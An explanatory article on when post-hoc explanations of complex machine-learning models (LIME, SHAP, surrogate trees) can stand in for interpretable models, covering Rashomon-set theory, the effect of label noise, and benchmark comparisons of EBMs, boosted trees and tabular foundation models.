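# When no accurate simple model is available: the conditions for relying on post-hoc explanations of complex models

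## The choice between a simple model and an explained complex one

A predictive model uses recorded facts about a case (its features) to predict an outcome. Machine learning fits such models to past cases, and banks, hospitals and courts use them to help make decisions about people. Some models are short enough to read in full, but others add together hundreds of components, and nobody can follow how the inputs lead to a prediction. An organisation that has to account for its predictions can use a readable model, or it can use an unreadable one and explain its predictions afterwards with a separate method. Researchers disagree about when the second option is good enough.

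FICO, the main credit-scoring company in the United States, supplied data on loan applicants for a 2018 competition. The data covered 23 features of people's credit histories and whether each person defaulted. The competition asked for explanations of complex models, and its organisers thought that no readable model would be accurate enough. Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models*, fitted both readable and complex models. One was a readable score that assigns points for each of 11 features and converts the total into a risk of default. Another was a set of boosted trees, which sums the outputs of many small decision trees. Each classified about 72% of unseen cases correctly.

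On those figures, the lender loses nothing by using the score. The choice is harder when the ensemble is a few points better and those points mean fewer bad loans and fewer good applicants turned away.

The score is a simple model, meaning that its users can follow the whole computation. Short rule lists, small decision trees and additive models also qualify, and researchers often call such models interpretable. The ensemble is a complex model, or black box. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, also applies "black box" to secret formulas, however short. Publishing a formula ends its secrecy, but complexity has no such obvious remedy.

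A post-hoc explanation is an account of a complex model's behaviour that a separate method produces after training. Most such methods build a surrogate, a simple model that imitates the complex model's outputs. The surrogate can be global, covering all inputs, or local, covering a single applicant and perhaps similar applicants.

Accuracy, fidelity and approximation error are easy to confuse. Accuracy is how often predictions match real outcomes. Fidelity is how often a surrogate's predictions match those of the complex model, and approximation error is how often they differ. *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* reports an early experiment in which Craven and Shavlik measured accuracy and fidelity on the records of 303 heart patients. Their neural network was 84.5% accurate. The decision tree they extracted from it had a fidelity of 94.1% and an accuracy of 81.8%,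 while a tree that a standard algorithm learned directly from the records was 71.0% accurate. Because the network and the extracted tree disagreed on 5.9% of patients, the tree could have been at most 5.9 points less accurate than the network, and it was 2.7 points less accurate.

An explanation is faithful if it names the features or computations that the model uses. Suppose the lender's ensemble penalises recent missed payments and has no access to age, but young applicants miss more payments. A surrogate that splits applicants by age could reproduce most of the ensemble's decisions, so a high-fidelity explanation would wrongly tell a refused applicant that age was the reason. Rudin makes the same point about race and predictions of reoffending. *A Unified Approach to Extract Interpretable Rules from Tree Ensembles* (2024) separates "external" fidelity, agreement in predictions, from "internal"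 fidelity, agreement in reasoning, and notes that rule extraction from tree ensembles lacks dedicated methods for assessing internal fidelity.

### How LIME, SHAP and surrogate trees work

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), from Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin's *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), fits a small linear model around one input. It first describes the input as a set of components that can be present or absent, such as the words of a text. For a loan application, "absent" might mean replacing a value with a typical one. LIME then switches off random subsets of the components, runs the complex model f on each variant z, and gives each variant a weight π(z) that shrinks with distance from the original. It looks for the linear model g, with at most K non-zero coefficients, that minimises the sum of π(z) · (f(z) − g(z))² over all variants. The coefficients of g are the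 explanation. If f bends sharply even close to the original input, a linear model may not fit well. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that one can estimate the quality of the fit from the same variants and show it to the user.

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) divides one prediction among the features. Suppose an ensemble predicts a 20% risk on average but 50% for an applicant with a nearly exhausted credit line and two missed payments. Suppose also that the expected prediction is 25% given the credit line alone and 35% given the missed payments alone. Each feature's contribution then depends on the order in which the features are revealed. If the credit line comes first, it adds 5 points and the missed payments add 25. If the missed payments come first, each adds 15. SHAP averages over the two orders, giving 10 points to the credit line and 20 to the missed payments, which add up to the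 30-point difference between this applicant and the average. For a set F of features, the contribution of feature i is the sum, over every subset S that excludes i, of |S|!(|F| − |S| − 1)!/|F|! times the change in expected prediction when i is added to S.

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, proved that Shapley values are the only additive division of a prediction among features with three properties: the parts sum to the prediction, absent features receive nothing, and a feature's share never falls when the model is changed to depend on it more. The proof applies to the exact values, which take a lot of computation. A common shortcut treats features as independent, and so averages over combinations of feature values that no real applicant has. Because the parts sum to the prediction by construction, the match is no evidence that the same explanation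 holds for the next applicant.

A global surrogate tree also needs a training set, but its labels come from the complex model instead of real outcomes. The lender runs the ensemble on many applications, records its decisions, and fits a tree to them. Ordinary tree-fitting runs short of examples in the deeper branches. Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017), in *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction*, address this by estimating how the features are distributed, sampling artificial inputs that satisfy the conditions along each branch, and labelling them with the complex model before choosing the next split. They then compare the tree with the model on held-out test inputs. Craven and Shavlik's earlier algorithm, Trepan, also uses the network to label extra inputs. It always expands the branch where the tree disagrees with the network on the most cases. In their experiments, it stopped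 at 15 internal nodes, because a tree grown until it matches the network everywhere is too large to read.

### Predicting the outcome and reproducing the model

Whether a simple model predicts defaults as well as the ensemble is a different question from whether it reproduces this particular ensemble. The answers can differ, and much confusion in the field comes from using evidence on one question to answer the other.

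Zhou (2004), in *Rule Extraction*, identified the conflict between accuracy and fidelity, and Bewley, in *Am I Building a White Box Agent or Interpreting a Black Box Agent?*, restates it in symbols. For an input x, h(x) is the true outcome, B(x) is the complex model's prediction, W(x) is the simple model's prediction, and ℓ is a loss between 0 and 1. The simple model's accuracy is 1 minus the average of ℓ(W(x), h(x)), and its fidelity is 1 minus the average of ℓ(W(x), B(x)). If the ensemble wrongly refuses an applicant, adjusting the simple model to accept that applicant raises its accuracy but lowers its fidelity, and adjusting it to refuse does the reverse. Zhou and Bewley both conclude that one has to choose. A lender that means to replace the ensemble should optimise for accuracy and can ignore fidelity, while one that means to keep it should optimise for fidelity. In the second case,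 a surrogate that predicts defaults better than the ensemble is a problem, since it may hide the ensemble's weaknesses.

One of Bastani and colleagues' tests shows how much the two measures can differ, because the surrogate tree closely matched a mediocre model. On a small prostate cancer dataset, their random forest, another kind of tree ensemble, predicted the outcome with an F1 score of only 0.749. F1 balances false alarms against misses, and a perfect score is 1. The surrogate tree scored 0.900 at matching the forest's predictions.

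A simple model may predict an outcome accurately even when no simple surrogate can closely approximate the complex model. Many different models often predict a noisy outcome about equally well, and a simple one may be among them, whereas a surrogate has to match one particular model. In *Interpretable Machine Learning*, Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021) accept that approximating a complicated function with a simpler one generally loses accuracy, but argue that choosing a simple model for the original task need not.

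A complex model is sometimes more accurate than a simple one. In *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026), the complex model reached an AUC (the chance of ranking a random positive case above a random negative one) of 0.917, against 0.900 for an additive model fitted to the outcomes. A predictor built from SHAP explanations reached 0.895. The paper concludes that an accurate black box with explanations performs well, since the explanations predict outcomes nearly as well as the additive model does. But two predictors can have similar AUCs and still disagree about a particular applicant, so a lender would need to measure separately how closely the explanations match the complex model before quoting them to anyone.

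### Rudin's mandates and the exceptions to them

Rudin argues that high-stakes decisions should be made with interpretable models rather than explained black boxes, and that the supposed trade-off between accuracy and interpretability is largely a myth when the data consist of meaningful features. A surrogate must be wrong somewhere, since a perfect one would make the original model unnecessary. Even a surrogate that agrees with the original in 90% of cases misdescribes the other tenth. A lender that uses a surrogate also has two models to troubleshoot instead of one. And a loan officer who knows something the database lacks, such as a job offer, cannot judge how much it should change the ensemble's estimate.

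Rudin concedes that interpretable models take more computation and expertise to build, and that companies selling individual predictions could lose their profits. Rudin also reports never having found a high-stakes application that needed a complete black box, in work across health care, criminal justice, energy and finance. This is one researcher's experience in fields where data often come as tables of meaningful features, so it is weaker evidence for images or text.

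The stronger of two policy proposals would bar organisations from deploying a black box for certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model with the same performance exists. The weaker would only require organisations that introduce black boxes to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. One problem with the ban is that nobody can prove that an equally accurate simple model does not exist, only that a search failed to find one. The reporting duty at least makes someone search, but the search may be poor. Rudin and colleagues observed in 2024 that CART, a tree algorithm from the 1980s that is still widely used, rarely produces a tree among the near-best ones, so a lender that reported CART's accuracy would overstate how much accuracy is lost by using a simple model. Rudin expects fear of criticism to keep organisations careful, which seems optimistic unless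 outsiders can access the data.

By 2024, Rudin and colleagues wanted interpretable models to be the default for many high-stakes decisions, with three exceptions. They accepted black boxes when the model is 100% accurate (their example was detecting lesions in medical images), when the task doesn't require a reason for the output, such as outlining an organ in a scan, and when there is no practical way to create an interpretable model. In the 2021 survey, black boxes were also acceptable for low-stakes uses such as advertising, but not for self-driving cars, however reliable, because someone will need to know why a crash happened.

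A perfect model, or a task that needs no reasons, hardly calls for an explanation. Post-hoc explanation matters most where nobody can build a good enough simple model and people still need reasons. The set of such cases changes over time. Large language models seem to be the clearest example, yet *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) aims for language models that are trained to be interpretable. It argues that post-hoc methods cannot guarantee their results on ordinary models, because standard training optimises only for prediction and does not tie predictions to variables that people can read.

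### What the explanation is for

Renftle, Trittenbach and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Any ML Model?*, list seven questions a spam filter's user might ask, including why the filter disagrees with the user and what really distinguishes spam from other mail. They find that current methods address only the question of how to represent the model as a simple function of attributes that people understand. Whether an answer to that question is useful depends on what the person wants to do with it. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) makes this precise by treating each use as a decision problem with its own possible actions and measure of success. On that view, an approximation error matters to the extent that it leads someone to a worse action. *GFGE* (2026), a framework for comparing explanation methods, also ties a method's suitability to the consequences of error.

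Developers use explanations to find faults in models. Ribeiro and colleagues had a text classifier that separated posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy on unseen examples. LIME showed that it relied on words from message headers, such as "Posting", which appeared in 22% of the training examples, 99% of them in the atheism class. Anyone could confirm the problem by counting words. Rough explanations are tolerable for this purpose because a false alarm leads only to a short check. Missing a fault is more serious, and an explanation that shows no fault is weak evidence that none exists.

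Scientists use explanations to suggest hypotheses, a purpose Craven and Shavlik already had in mind. If a surrogate model misleads them, they waste only an experiment, provided they test the hypothesis before believing it.

A doctor or loan officer deciding whether to accept a prediction can tolerate less error in its explanation. Average fidelity over thousands of cases is little help in judging a single case, and the most damaging error is a plausible explanation for a wrong prediction.

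*Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) distinguishes three things the person affected may want: justification for using the model at all, recourse (what to change to get a different result), and grounds for contesting the decision already made. A true reason may help with one of these but not another. For example, an applicant with too much debt and too short a credit history could be told about the debt, pay it off, and be refused again. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026) tested explanations of denied requests from 20 language models. When a denial had several reasons, an explanation's fidelity was no better than chance at predicting whether its advice would work (AUC 0.49). For smaller open models on denials with a single reason, the AUC was 0.93.

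Auditors and regulators need to know whether the lender follows the rules, and those rules partly determine what counts as a faithful explanation. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) examines a procedure that researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed for adverse action notices, the letters that tell applicants why they were refused. It argues that the choice of a faithfulness measure must depend on what the explanation is meant to explain, the disclosure rules and the purposes behind those rules. Random errors spread evenly over applicants might do an audit little harm. But a surrogate that agrees with the ensemble on 99% of applications could still ruin an audit if the remaining 1% come from the applicants whom the ensemble treats unlawfully.

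## Theory: when data allow a simple model to be accurate

Failing to find an accurate simple model does little to show that none exists, so it would help to know beforehand whether one is likely to exist. The main theory on this question builds on the statistician Leo Breiman's 2001 observation that many different models often fit the same data about equally well, which he called the Rashomon effect. The theory's central claim is that when a dataset has many good models, some of them are probably simple.

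### The Rashomon set and ratio

Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2022) make this claim precise in *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models*. Let F be a class of models, such as all decision trees up to seven levels deep, and let L̂(f) be the average loss of model f on the training data. If f̂ is the model in F with the lowest loss, the Rashomon set with tolerance θ contains every model f in F for which L̂(f) ≤ L̂(f̂) + θ. When the loss is the error rate and θ is 0.01, these are the models whose training accuracy is within one percentage point of the best. The Rashomon ratio is the fraction of F in this set, measured by count if F is finite and by volume if F is continuous. The ratio depends on the class and the tolerance as well as the data.

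In one example task, the single input x is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and the outcome is positive exactly when x exceeds 0.37. The class F contains every rule of the form "predict positive if x exceeds t". A rule with threshold t is wrong on the inputs between t and 0.37, so with unlimited data its loss is |t − 0.37|. With a tolerance of 0.05, the Rashomon set contains the thresholds from 0.32 to 0.42, and the Rashomon ratio is 0.10. If a rule counts as simple when its threshold is a multiple of 0.25, none of the five simple rules is in the set. The nearest, with a threshold of 0.25, is wrong on 12% of inputs.

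### The packing argument

Semenova and colleagues consider a complex class of models that contains a simple class. For example, linear models with arbitrary coefficients include all scoring systems that use a few whole-number coefficients. Semenova and colleagues also need a distance between models, which measures how much the models' outputs differ. For the threshold rules, this distance can be the share of inputs on which two rules disagree.

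Suppose that every model in the complex class's Rashomon set is within distance δ of a simple model. The set's packing number is the largest number of its models that can all be more than 2δ apart. Balls of radius δ around these models do not overlap, and each contains at least one simple model, so the number of simple models is at least the packing number. A bigger and more spread-out Rashomon set has a higher packing number, so it guarantees more simple models.

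The simple models also have to be accurate, so Semenova and colleagues assume that the loss is smooth, meaning that if two models are a distance d apart, their losses on any case differ by at most Kd, for some constant K. A simple model within δ of a member of the set then has a loss at most Kδ higher than that member's. If the member is near the edge of the set, the simple model could fall just outside the tolerance. In their 2024 account of the argument, Rudin and colleagues avoid this problem by counting only balls that lie inside the set.

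In the threshold example, no rule is more than 0.125 away from a simple one, so δ is 0.125 and a ball is an interval of length 0.25. The Rashomon set is only 0.10 long, so no ball fits inside it and the argument does not guarantee that it contains a simple rule. It could still contain one by chance, as it would if the true threshold were 0.27. A small Rashomon set therefore does not prove that simple models must be inaccurate.

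The argument also fails if all the simple models are far from the accurate ones. Suppose borrowers tend to default when exactly one of two conditions holds. An additive model gives each condition a fixed number of points, so it cannot represent this pattern, and no additive model will be close to the complex models that capture it, however many of those there are. The argument also fails without smoothness, because a simple model can then be close to a good model and still perform badly. This could happen if the loss gives very heavy weight to a few rare mistakes, because two models that agree on nearly every borrower could differ on those cases.

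Rudin and colleagues think it reasonable to assume that simple models lie close to complex ones. They point out that shallow trees approximate deeper ones and that any set of boosted trees is equivalent to a single, deeper tree. But that single tree may be far too large to read. In the theorem, "simple" means only that a model belongs to a smaller class, which doesn't guarantee that people can follow it. In the threshold example, simple rules would qualify easily if multiples of 0.01 counted as simple.

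Semenova and colleagues also calculate how large the ratio would have to be if the simple models were a random sample of the complex class. With 100,000 simple models, a ratio of 0.0053% would be enough for their accuracy guarantee to hold with 99% probability. The ratios they estimated for seven-level trees were far smaller. Even a "large" one was around 10⁻³⁷%, at which a random sample would need more than 10³⁹ simple models. They call the random-sample assumption artificial, and a well-chosen simple class should cover the complex one more evenly than chance would. Still, a Rashomon set that is large compared with those of other datasets can be a tiny part of its class, and its size alone does not show that it contains a readable model.

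### How noise makes room for simple models

Many outcomes are partly random. For example, one of two borrowers with identical records may lose a job and fail to repay. We can add this randomness to the threshold example by flipping each outcome with probability r. A rule is then wrong with probability r on inputs where it agrees with the true threshold, because it errs only if the outcome was flipped, and with probability 1 − r on the other inputs, because it errs unless the outcome was flipped. A rule with threshold t disagrees with the true one on a share |t − 0.37| of inputs, so its loss is r + (1 − 2r)|t − 0.37|.

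With r = 0.3, the best rule has a loss of 0.30. With a tolerance of 0.05, every threshold from 0.245 to 0.495 now qualifies, and the ratio rises from 0.10 to 0.25. The simple rule at 0.25 qualifies, with a loss of 0.348. A multiple of 0.25 would have qualified wherever the true threshold lay, because the interval is now just long enough to hold one ball.

Noise has shrunk the differences in loss between the rules, so more of them fall within the same tolerance. But the simple rule and the true one still disagree on 12% of inputs. Whether this matters depends on where the noise comes from. If it comes from real chance events, the lender that uses the simple rule loses only 4.8 points of accuracy. If it comes from clerical errors in the records, the borrowers' real outcomes follow the 0.37 threshold exactly, and the simple rule gets 12% of them wrong, although a test on the faulty records would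 show a gap of only 4.8 points.

The factor 1 − 2r also appears in a more general result. Many methods for fitting simple models minimise the error rate plus a penalty λ multiplied by the model's size, such as its number of leaves. Boner, Chen and colleagues proved in *Using Noise to Infer Aspects of Simplicity Without Learning* that, on average over the random flips, flipping labels with probability ρ has the same effect on the best model as raising the penalty from λ to λ/(1 − 2ρ). At 30% noise, the penalty per leaf is two and a half times as large. The best model for the noisy data is therefore no more complex than before. When Boner and colleagues added noise to recidivism and credit datasets, the best trees lost leaves, while their accuracy on the cleaner test data stayed stable. The equivalence holds for uniform noise, but not when some groups of borrowers have noisier records than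 others. In small samples, a single draw of noise can also give a different result from the average.

The example shows only how noise shrinks differences in loss when data are unlimited. Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, describe a longer route to simple models in four steps, which also involves limited data and the analyst's own choices:

1. Noise makes a model's loss more variable from case to case. In the threshold example without noise, the best rule is never wrong and the variance of its loss is zero. At 30% noise, the variance is 0.21.
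2. When losses vary more, performance on the training data is a poorer guide to performance on new cases. Semenova and colleagues bound the gap for models in the true Rashomon set, which they define by expected loss on new cases instead of training loss. The main term of the bound is √(2σ² log(N/ε)/n), where σ² is the largest variance of the loss in that set, N is the number of models in it, n is the number of training cases and 1 − ε is the probability that the bound holds.
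3. The analyst notices the gap by testing models on held-back data, and switches to a simpler class. The researchers simulated this by adding noise to four real datasets and letting cross-validation choose the depth of a decision tree. The more noise they added, the shallower the chosen tree.
4. The simpler class has a higher Rashomon ratio, because making a class more complex adds bad models faster than good ones. Semenova and colleagues proved this for full decision trees under certain assumptions about their leaves and features, and found the same pattern in calculations on 19 datasets. The packing argument may then show that an even simpler class contains a good model.

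The fourth step is less informative than it may seem, because a ratio can rise when the class shrinks, even if the class gains no good models. Semenova and colleagues provide better evidence in another experiment, which kept the class fixed. They added up to 25% label noise to 12 datasets and counted the near-best trees of depth four. On average, the number of trees in the Rashomon set rose with the noise. For most of the datasets, the trees' predictions also became more diverse. But the researchers acknowledge that the link between noise and larger Rashomon sets rests mostly on experiments like this one, not on tight theoretical bounds.

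The number of training cases, n, also matters because the bound in the second step shrinks as n grows. At the same level of noise, a lender with ten million records therefore has less reason to simplify its model than one with ten thousand. The four-step route explains why added complexity often does not improve accuracy on noisy data of limited size, but it does not imply that the process that generated the data is simple.

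### Imitation and other noise-free tasks

Suppose the lender's complex model has learned the threshold 0.37, and the lender wants a simple surrogate to explain it. The surrogate's labels are the complex model's outputs, which never vary for the same input, so r is zero again. The simple rule at 0.25 has a fidelity of only 88%. If the same rule replaced the complex model at 30% noise, it would be 65.2% accurate, compared with the complex model's 70%. More noise in the outcomes would narrow this gap further but leave the fidelity at 88%.

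As Rudin and colleagues point out, imitation generally brings back the trade-off between simplicity and fit, because the outputs being imitated contain no noise. How much fidelity the lender loses depends on which complex model it chose. At 30% noise, a model with a threshold of 0.27 would also have been within the tolerance, and the simple rule would match it on 98% of inputs. A lender that knows it will have to explain its model could therefore look among the near-best complex models for one that is easy to imitate.

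Some real-world tasks have almost no noise. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, gives the example of recognising a chair in a photograph, where the correct answer for a given picture never changes. Very complex neural networks dominate such tasks in vision and language, but Rudin argues that they have brought little improvement on noisy problems. Rudin worked on one noisy problem, predicting manhole fires and explosions in New York from dispatchers' notes and records of underground cables going back to the 1880s. Complex methods did no better than logistic regression, a linear model that estimates probabilities. Power engineers who could read the simpler model helped to find faults in the data.

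The Rashomon set can be large even when noise is low. Rudin and colleagues give the example of MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, on which almost any method does well because the digits are far apart in the data. The theory gives the least support to simple models when a complicated rule determines the outcome and there is little noise. Even then, a simple model that happens to suit the task may still exist, but the theory does not guarantee one.

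### Telling whether the set is large

For some model classes, software can now list the whole Rashomon set. The TreeFARMS algorithm, for example, finds every near-best sparse decision tree. This is impossible for broader classes, so Semenova and colleagues suggest a quick substitute, which is to run several very different algorithms and compare their scores. If a random forest, boosted trees and a support vector machine (a method that can draw curved boundaries between categories) reach about the same accuracy, as they roughly do on the FICO credit data, there may be many good models, and it may be worth searching for a simple one.

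They tested the idea on 38 classification datasets, using those three algorithms plus logistic regression and CART. For each train-test split of each dataset, they sampled 250,000 seven-level trees to estimate what share had an error within five points of the lowest that any of the algorithms achieved. On the datasets with the largest ratios, the five algorithms' training scores were within about five points of one another, and their test errors were close to their training errors.

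The rule of thumb infers a large Rashomon set from similar scores across algorithms, which is less secure than the reverse inference. Semenova and colleagues report a strong correlation between similar scores and large Rashomon sets, but similar scores can have another cause. In the noise-free threshold example, any competent algorithm with enough data would put its threshold close to 0.37 and make almost no errors, yet the Rashomon set is small and contains no simple rule. Five points is also a generous margin for a lender to whom two points are worth a lot of money. If logistic regression or CART is among the algorithms that score well, the lender may already have its simple model and not need the theory. The rule is most useful when only complex methods have scored well so far, or when simpler methods have produced models that are still too long to read.

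### Finding the model

A proof that a good simple model exists does not identify it. Finding the best sparse model is generally NP-hard for decision trees, rule lists and linear models with whole-number coefficients, so no known method is fast on every dataset. With 20 yes-or-no features, there are about 758 million ways to fill a full three-level tree with questions, and adding a fourth level multiplies that number by about 7 billion. Semenova and colleagues offer their theory partly as a reason to attempt such searches, which analysts tend to avoid when they have no assurance of success.

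Older software such as CART chooses one split at a time and then prunes the result, without optimising the tree as a whole. Rudin argues that Breiman, who helped to invent CART, wrongly took its middling accuracy as a limit on decision trees in general. Newer algorithms optimise the whole tree, and Rudin reports that they can find accurate, sparse trees in seconds or minutes even on large datasets. Finding the optimal tree is NP-hard, but NP-hardness concerns the worst case, and many practical problems are easier.

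For noisy tabular data, Rudin and colleagues recommend that analysts first measure the accuracy of black-box models and then try to match it with interpretable methods from the 2020s. They would start with sparse additive models, because trees are harder to optimise. If analysts want a tree, one method narrows the search by taking candidate splits from a boosted ensemble. If these methods still fall well short of the black box, analysts have much better evidence that they need the extra complexity than if they had tried only CART.

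## Benchmarks: how often simple models match complex ones

On the FICO credit data, simple models were at least as accurate as complex ones. Rudin and colleagues tested seven methods on ten held-out portions of the data. The highest average AUC, 0.806, came from a two-layer additive model, which computes a partial score from each group of related features and then combines the scores. Logistic regression reached 0.801, an eight-layer neural network 0.792 and boosted trees 0.789. Each method's AUC varied by around 0.025 between portions, so the ranking means little, but the results don't suggest that complexity helped. Even a single decision tree with seven leaves, which the software found in eight seconds, classified about 72% of applicants correctly.

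FICO seems to have picked applicants who were hard to classify, with a high risk of default and about as many defaulters as repayers. Rudin and colleagues take the simple models' success on this group as a promising sign for other high-stakes problems, but that inference is doubtful because hard cases are often noisy, and simple models do relatively well on noisy data. A complex model might gain more on a less noisy population.

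A single dataset can't show how common such results are. Larger comparisons often use one method, the explainable boosting machine, to represent the best that simple models can do.

### How an explainable boosting machine works

An explainable boosting machine (EBM) is an additive model developed at Microsoft Research. For a yes-or-no outcome, it predicts the log-odds, which is the logarithm of the probability that the outcome happens divided by the probability that it doesn't:

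log-odds = β₀ + Σ fᵢ(xᵢ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here β₀ is a constant, each fᵢ is a curve for one feature, and each fᵢⱼ is a surface for a pair of features.

*Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (Liyanage and Thayasivam, 2025) describes how an explainable boosting machine (EBM) is trained. The algorithm fits a shallow decision tree to the model's current errors using only the first feature, does the same with each of the other features in turn, and repeats the cycle many times. Because each of these trees uses only one feature, whereas ordinary boosted trees mix several, the trees for a given feature add up to a single curve, which the software stores as a lookup table. The algorithm then adds surfaces for the pairs of features that would most reduce the remaining error. It repeats the process on different subsamples of the data and averages the results.

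A lender's EBM might start from log-odds of −1.4, or a 20% risk of default. For one applicant, a nearly exhausted credit line adds 0.8, two missed payments add 0.5, and the combination adds another 0.1. The total is 0, or a 50% risk. The EBM makes its prediction by adding these numbers, whereas SHAP values are calculated afterward to explain an ensemble's prediction. The EBM also adds the same 0.5 for every applicant who has missed two payments.

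### Comparisons across many datasets

The EBM software's documentation includes a small benchmark, which Liyanage and Thayasivam reproduce. The EBM and XGBoost, a popular version of boosted trees, were within 0.001 AUC of each other at predicting incomes and detecting card fraud. On a heart disease dataset, the EBM scored 0.898 and XGBoost 0.851. But logistic regression scored 0.895, so XGBoost was probably a poor baseline for that dataset.

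Krishnamoorthy (2026) had less reason to favour EBMs, because *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* introduces a rival method. On 40 datasets, the EBM had an average AUC of 0.9188, compared with 0.9174 for LightGBM (another version of boosted trees) and 0.9168 for XGBoost. The EBM led because of 16 artificial datasets, included to test how methods handle interactions between features. On the 24 real datasets, LightGBM came first with 0.9094, followed by the EBM with 0.9080 and XGBoost with 0.9079. These averages are nearly equal, although one method may have clearly won on individual datasets.

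*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets. It included no complex models, so it cannot measure the accuracy gap between simple and complex models, but it helps with choosing which simple methods to try. On the 137 datasets that required predicting a number, EBMs and symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula, did best, and plain linear models did badly. On the 79 yes-or-no datasets, the EBM had a slight lead and most other methods were hard to tell apart. Billa and colleagues also tried to predict the best method for a yes-or-no dataset from properties such as its size and how much the two classes overlap, but mostly failed, so an analyst has to try several methods.

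Their results for trees are less encouraging than Rudin's account of the newer tree algorithms. Optimal sparse trees were smaller than ordinary ones but slightly less accurate, and they took about a hundred times as long to train.

### Where complex models win

Some of the strongest complex models are now tabular foundation models, a new family of neural networks trained in advance on large collections of tables, often artificial ones. For example, a lender can give the network the records of past borrowers and a new application, and it predicts the outcome without further training.

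These models dominate the public leaderboard that Erickson, Purucker and colleagues introduced in *TabArena* (2025). They examined 1,053 datasets from earlier benchmarks and kept 51, after discarding duplicates, artificial data and tasks with no practical use. The leaderboard uses Elo ratings, as in chess. A method with a 400-point lead over another should beat it 91% of the time. In June 2025, the best EBM entry had a rating of 1,292 and the best entry for CatBoost, a third version of boosted trees, had 1,489. That gap implies that CatBoost should win on about three datasets in four. At that point, foundation models were ahead only on small datasets.

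By the end of October 2026, foundation models held all of the top ten places among 99 entries, according to the table that Cheng, Gao and colleagues (2026) published in *TabAbax*. It includes these results:

| Method | Elo rating | Improvability |
|---|---|---|
| Kumo-Tabular (foundation model) | 1,957 | 4.4% |
| CatBoost (boosted trees) | 1,400 | 16.7% |
| EBM | 1,254 | 20.6% |
| Linear models | 988 | 33.8% |

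Elo counts a tiny win the same as a large one, so it can exaggerate differences that hardly matter. Improvability measures the size of those differences, as the percentage by which the best method's error is lower than the given method's, averaged over datasets. For example, if an EBM has an AUC of 0.90, its error is 0.10, and an improvability of 20% means that the best method reaches an AUC of 0.92. The EBM entry is a weighted combination of EBMs with different settings, which is harder to interpret than a single EBM. With default settings, the EBM's Elo rating was 1,192.

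Two other sources report the advantage of foundation models in more familiar units, but over boosted trees rather than simple models. *TabTune* (2025) puts it at 2 to 4 percentage points of accuracy. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) reports an average score of 0.854 for the foundation model TabPFN and 0.828 for XGBoost on 49 classification datasets, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.010 to 0.047 for the difference.

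Most of the evidence that simple models perform about as well as complex ones comes from comparisons with boosted trees and older neural networks. Neither the FICO comparison nor Krishnamoorthy's included a foundation model. The EBM's improvability on TabArena was 14.4% in June 2025 and has risen since because competing models have improved. An older finding that a simple model matched the best complex one may therefore no longer hold.

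TabArena may also understate what simple models can do, because it uses each dataset's features as given. Erickson and colleagues acknowledge that better features could change the rankings. The foundation model described in *TabPFN-3* (2026) beat all the tuned conventional models on TabArena, but *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow* (2026) reports mixed results for it against XGBoost. It scored higher on a diabetes dataset (0.842 to 0.828) but lower on the intensive-care datasets MIMIC (0.792 to 0.819) and eICU (0.759 to 0.792).

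A lender may choose a foundation model for its accuracy, but researchers still have a very limited understanding of how these networks compute their predictions (*TabPFN Through The Looking Glass*, 2026). In *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression*, Miftachov, Charron and Valentin (2026) changed the last layer so that each prediction is a weighted average of past outcomes, and matched existing foundation models on 55 datasets. A loan officer could then see which past borrowers counted most towards a decision, but the earlier layers, which determine which borrowers count as similar, remain opaque.

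### Whether an EBM is still simple

Krishnamoorthy counted the parts that a reviewer would have to inspect to check a whole model. The EBMs had 3,273 table cells on average, while XGBoost had 1,708 leaves and LightGBM 3,415. These counts are not quite comparable, because a person can view neighbouring cells together as a curve but cannot do the same with the leaves of hundreds of trees. Still, an EBM with 23 features could have 23 curves and up to 253 surfaces, one for each pair of features.

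Koike (2026), in *BAM*, argues that EBMs often learn curves so irregular, with such sharp local fluctuations, that practitioners cannot interpret them or check them against what they know. If a curve shows the risk of default dipping at an income of $41,000 and rising again at $43,000, a loan officer can't tell whether the dip reflects a real pattern among borrowers or noise in the data.

How much this matters depends on the use. To explain a refusal, a lender only needs to look up the applicant's values and list the largest contributions, and that list is exact however jagged the curves are. An auditor, however, has to check every curve and surface. An EBM with a dozen smooth curves is simple enough to understand as a whole, but with dozens of jagged surfaces, only its individual predictions are simple to explain.

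Smaller models were somewhat less accurate in Krishnamoorthy's tests. RuleFit, which selects rules from an ensemble of trees, needed about 130 rules and terms. Its average AUC on the real datasets was 0.9003, almost a point below LightGBM. Krishnamoorthy's own two methods were similar in size and accuracy. Koike allows only surfaces with a simple bell shape. On six benchmarks, these models matched standard additive models and came close to models with unrestricted surfaces. Anyone reporting that a simple model is as accurate as a complex one should therefore state the simple model's size.

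### Showing that no accurate simple model is available

An organisation that keeps a complex model on the grounds that no simple one is good enough ought to show that it has searched properly for a simple one. Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues (2026) give a good example of how to do this in *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening*, although their results favoured the simple model. They used the answers of 442,067 people in a 2022 US health survey to predict which of them had ever had a heart attack. They decided beforehand that an EBM would count as good enough if its AUC was less than 0.005 below that of its rivals. This is a non-inferiority test, which checks whether a method is worse by more than a set margin.

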